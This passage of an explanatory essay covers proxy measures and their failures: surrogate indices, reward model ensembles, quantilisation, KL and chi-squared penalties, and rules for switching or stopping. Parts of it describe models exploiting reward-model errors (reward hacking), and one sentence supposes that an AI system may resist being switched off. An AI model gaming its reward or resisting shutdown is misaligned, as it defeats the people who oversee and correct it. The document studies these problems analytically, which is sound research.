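For example, past pupils might have been 0.3 percentage points more likely to finish school for each extra mark in mathematics, and 0.5 points more likely for each extra mark in reading. A reform that adds 4 marks in mathematics and 2 in reading should then raise the share of pupils who finish by 2.2 points (0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2).

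The key assumption, taken from Prentice's test, is that among people with the same early measurements, those who received the treatment have the same expected outcome as those who did not. This fails if the treatment affects the outcome through a route that nobody measured, as the drug that damages the liver did. Adding measurements covers more routes, so an index of several surrogates is usually safer than any one of them. The method also requires a fair comparison within the trial, and early measurements that predict the outcome equally well in both sets of records.

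A hidden common cause can bias the index even when the measurements cover every route by which a change affects the long-run outcome. People with plenty of free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. An index that ignores free time therefore overstates how much this week's use affects next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such an index overestimates long-run effects and may even miss that a change has driven users away.

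Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. Without using those long-run results, the researchers built an index of early employment, earnings and welfare payments from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares estimates from the index with the assumption that the average effect so far would last.

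| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index gave an estimate close to the true value, while the simple method's estimate was nearly twice the true value. Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, and the early advantage faded. The index allowed for this because it used records from the other places, which showed how much early work tends to last.

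Athey and colleagues also used the nine-year results to check the assumptions. With one quarter of data, people in the programme still did 5.2 points better than their early measurements implied. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. But the other check failed, because Riverside's residents later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early records. Without the assumption that no route is missing, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. A government in the 1980s, without the nine-year results, would have had to accept that assumption untested and could not have known to wait for six quarters instead of three. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies.

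In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, partly because some surrogates were missing. They found no sign that the bias was smaller when the index predicted the outcome more accurately in past records. The index's standard errors were about half as large as those for the real outcomes, because it leaves out much of the luck in people's later lives. These small standard errors can give false confidence because they don't include the bias.

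An index can also guide choices. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which digital subscribers to The Boston Globe should get discounts. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. Choosing subscribers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the newspaper was already doing.

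Online companies face this problem constantly because most of their experiments last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. However, two months is a short time, and companies usually end experiments that start badly, so they seldom learn how those would have turned out.

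The experts also preferred an index learned from past experiments to one learned from records of ordinary users, since those records contain more hidden common causes. But even an index learned from experiments may fail once people try to raise it. One participant imagined a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. The index would rise, although no past experiment had raised activity that way.

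### Combining several proxies

Someone who has no records of the outcome may still have several proxies for it. Averaging them tends to cancel errors that are independent of each other. For example, suppose a pupil's knowledge is worth 60 marks and their exam technique adds 6 marks to any test. Luck adds 5 marks on the first test and takes away 4 on the second and 1 on the third, so the pupil scores 71, 62 and 65. The average is 66, because the luck cancels out but the 6 marks for technique remain, as they would however many tests were averaged.

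The same thing happens to k, the share of a high score we should expect to find in the outcome. If the outcome and the luck in each test both have a variance of 1, k is 0.50 for one test, 0.80 for the average of four and 0.99 for the average of 100. If technique also adds an error common to all the tests, with a variance of 0.5, these figures fall to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.66, and adding more tests can never raise k above 0.67.

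In AI training, the proxy can be a reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They combined the scores cautiously, for example by giving each answer the lowest score from any of the models. The idea is that the models' scores will differ on unfamiliar answers, so an answer that only one model scores highly should not win. They measured the results with a large gold model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In best-of-n sampling, combining the scores this way almost eliminated the late fall in the gold model's score. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence prevented it.

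Later results were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models work better when their members start from separately pretrained language models than when they differ only in the last stage of training. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. For example, five reward models that had each fitted a straight line to answers of 50 to 150 words would all rate a 600-word answer as excellent. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

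### Choosing at random among the better options

Even if nobody can improve the proxy, the chooser can rely on it less. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed doing this through quantilisation. The chooser starts with a source of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take or the answers an untrained model might give, ranks these by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

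Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth works well in the earlier example of 100 plans, where ten are helpful but the highest-scoring plan is disastrous. The top tenth contains the disastrous plan, worth −1, and nine helpful plans, worth 1 each, so the average outcome is 0.8.

The guarantee behind the method does not depend on knowing which plans are disastrous. Picking from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely as before, so for any kind of damage,

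average damage ≤ average damage from ordinary choices / q

Quantilisation limits the damage but doesn't ensure a gain. If the disastrous plan were worth −50, a random choice among all 100 plans would average −0.4, and a random choice from the top tenth would average −4.1. Quantilisation is therefore unsuitable when ordinary behaviour already carries a small risk of something terrible. The limit also weakens over a series of choices, because an agent that picks from the top tenth three times in a row can be 1,000 times as likely to take a particular sequence of actions as one that picks from all the options each time.

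### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers more often let the system maximise, but subtract a penalty for moving away from its normal behaviour:

objective = proxy score − λ × distance from normal behaviour

A larger λ keeps the system closer to its normal behaviour. The usual measure of this distance for language models is the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with this penalty gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than training without it, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

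Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. If errors are independent of the outcome and exceed x with probability 1/x³, about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 1,500. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. It can get the same increase with a divergence of 0.02 nats by giving answers with errors ten times as large, a tenth as often. Using ever larger and rarer errors, the model can bring the penalty as close to zero as required, whatever the value of λ, while its answers are on average no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving one-in-a-billion answers 1 per cent of the time would raise the score by only about 0.06.

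The outcome stays where it started, so the result is a shortfall. It also shows only that such behaviour exists, and a training run might never find it. Most of the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a guarantee by measuring distance differently. Their χ² divergence is the average, over normal behaviour, of

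(new frequency / normal frequency − 1)²

Squaring makes this penalty far more sensitive to behaviour that used to be extremely rare. The penalty is about 100,000 for the model that gives one-in-a-billion answers 1 per cent of the time, and about a million for the version with rarer answers, even though that version has a lower KL penalty.

If the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of r under normal behaviour, then

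gain in outcome ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1, a system that raises the proxy by 0.8 must raise the outcome by at least 0.40. With r = 0.5, the outcome could fall by 0.13.

The two results do not conflict, because they concern different penalties. The guarantee also requires errors with finite variance, which rules out the heaviest tails. Laidlaw and colleagues apply their penalty to the situations a system ends up in as well as to its actions, because a small change in steering can put a car somewhere it has never been. Their penalty prevented failures better than the usual KL penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and in training a language model on human feedback.

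Someone still has to measure the outcome in a sample of normal behaviour to know r. If normal behaviour is poor, a penalty strong enough to be safe may also prevent most of the improvement people wanted.

Employers can put less pressure on people to maximise a measure by keeping bonuses small, or by rewarding a fixed standard instead of the highest score. Manheim expects salespeople who only have to reach a set number to be less likely to steal credit from colleagues or annoy customers. But people can become complacent once they reach a standard, and a limit can become a target. After regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, which may have left some more tired than before.

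### Switching to a different proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person would find the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small increase in resources would add the most value, and make them the new proxy.

In the happiness example, suppose a society has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6. Each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before, so a small increase in beauty takes only a quarter of the resources needed for the same increase in happiness. The proxy should therefore switch to beauty. As beauty rises to 3, happiness falls to 3.58, and the total rises to 6.58. The total peaks at 6.64, when both are at 3.32 and equally sensitive to extra resources. If nobody intervened at that point, the optimiser would keep raising beauty until no happiness was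 left.

With more features, this rule guarantees improvement but may stop short of the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a second rule reaches it. Under this rule, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser must leave all the others unchanged. Both rules assume that the optimiser wastes nothing, changes things slowly relative to how often its objective is revised, and doesn't stop anybody from revising it.

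Neth objects that the rules need the measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. Any feature might become the most sensitive one, so somebody must be able to measure them all. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing how each feature affects true value. The second rule further requires holding constant things that nobody can measure.

This objection is strong against the guarantees but weaker against the practice of switching. In the example, people only need to notice that beauty has become the scarcer of the two, which they can often do without measuring either. A ministry could see that reading for pleasure had nearly disappeared from its schools and start to reward it, but it could not do this for something no one had thought of.

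### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's less demanding rule is to use the best available proxy until the outcome starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. The chooser needs to know only whether the outcome is rising or falling, whereas Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between proxy and outcome.

Neth's rule does very well for the society that starts with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty. A frugal optimiser first uses up the spare resources, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. The next step lowers the total, so the society stops there. But if people notice the loss only when beauty has dropped to 1, the total has already fallen to 5.17, below the initial 6.

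Neth recognises that such delays are a problem, and Sigerson and colleagues give two real cases. Facebook removed several measures of quality, including one that detected clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Anyone applying the rule in the first month would have kept the change. YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. The rule would have ended this change at three weeks, before watch time recovered. Activity and watch time are also only proxies for what users want, so detecting a change in the real outcome could take even longer.

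The outcome can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, or rise for reasons that hide the damage. Neth leaves this problem open. A comparison group often solves it, as when Scotland was used to assess English waiting times, but some people or places must stay outside the scheme. Stopping may also be impossible, since a government may have legal reasons to continue a policy and an AI system may resist being switched off.

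The rule is still worth following when the effects of maximising a proxy appear quickly and are reversible. It offers little protection against a slow or irreversible loss, because by the time anyone sees the decline, it is too late for stopping to help.

### Making the measure harder to game

Whoever chooses a measure also has to anticipate how other people will exploit it. Manheim suggests several designs that make it harder to exploit, but each has a drawback.

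One way to narrow the gap is to keep the measure secret, as schools do with exam questions. Pupils who know which subject will be tested, but not the questions, have to learn the subject. Secrecy works only if people understand the goal, and it becomes less effective as they see who gets rewarded and work out why. It can also seem unfair, and managers who are judged by the same results may be tempted to leak the measure. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it.

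Random choice is an alternative that people can know about in advance. If a ministry tests four subjects but rewards schools for only one, chosen by lot after the exams, a school that drills a single subject has a one-in-four chance of benefiting. Random inspection dates would also have made it harder for English hospitals to bring in extra staff while officials were measuring their waits. But a school that improved in three subjects may get nothing because the fourth was drawn, and teachers may try less hard as a result.

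Measuring more things can reduce the neglect of unmeasured work. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science, art and sport don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a crude measure, such as hours spent on art, reduces the pressure to drop art. However, every new measure adds new ways to cheat and makes it harder to tell what matters most. Adding more written tests helps little if pupils can cheat on all of them, and it takes up more teaching time.

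An employer can also decide how to judge the work after seeing it. Staff then can't aim at a known formula, and the employer can disregard a figure that somebody has obviously inflated. But the employer may choose whichever measure favours a friend or justifies a decision already made, and feedback comes too late to guide the work. To limit this discretion, Manheim suggests publishing a list of measures beforehand and afterwards only dropping some of them or changing their weights, preferably with an outsider making the decision.

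Manheim supports these proposals with examples and reasoning, but reports no trials comparing them. The proposals deal mainly with gaming, so they would not have helped the patients in the arrhythmia trial, whose doctors were not trying to game any measure.

Sometimes it is best to keep the measurement and remove the reward. A company could use performance figures to find employees who are doing well and ask them to help colleagues who are struggling. Keeping the reward away is difficult, though. Researchers developed the phonics check for six-year-olds in English schools to identify children at risk of falling behind in reading, but officials soon began using it to judge teachers and schools.
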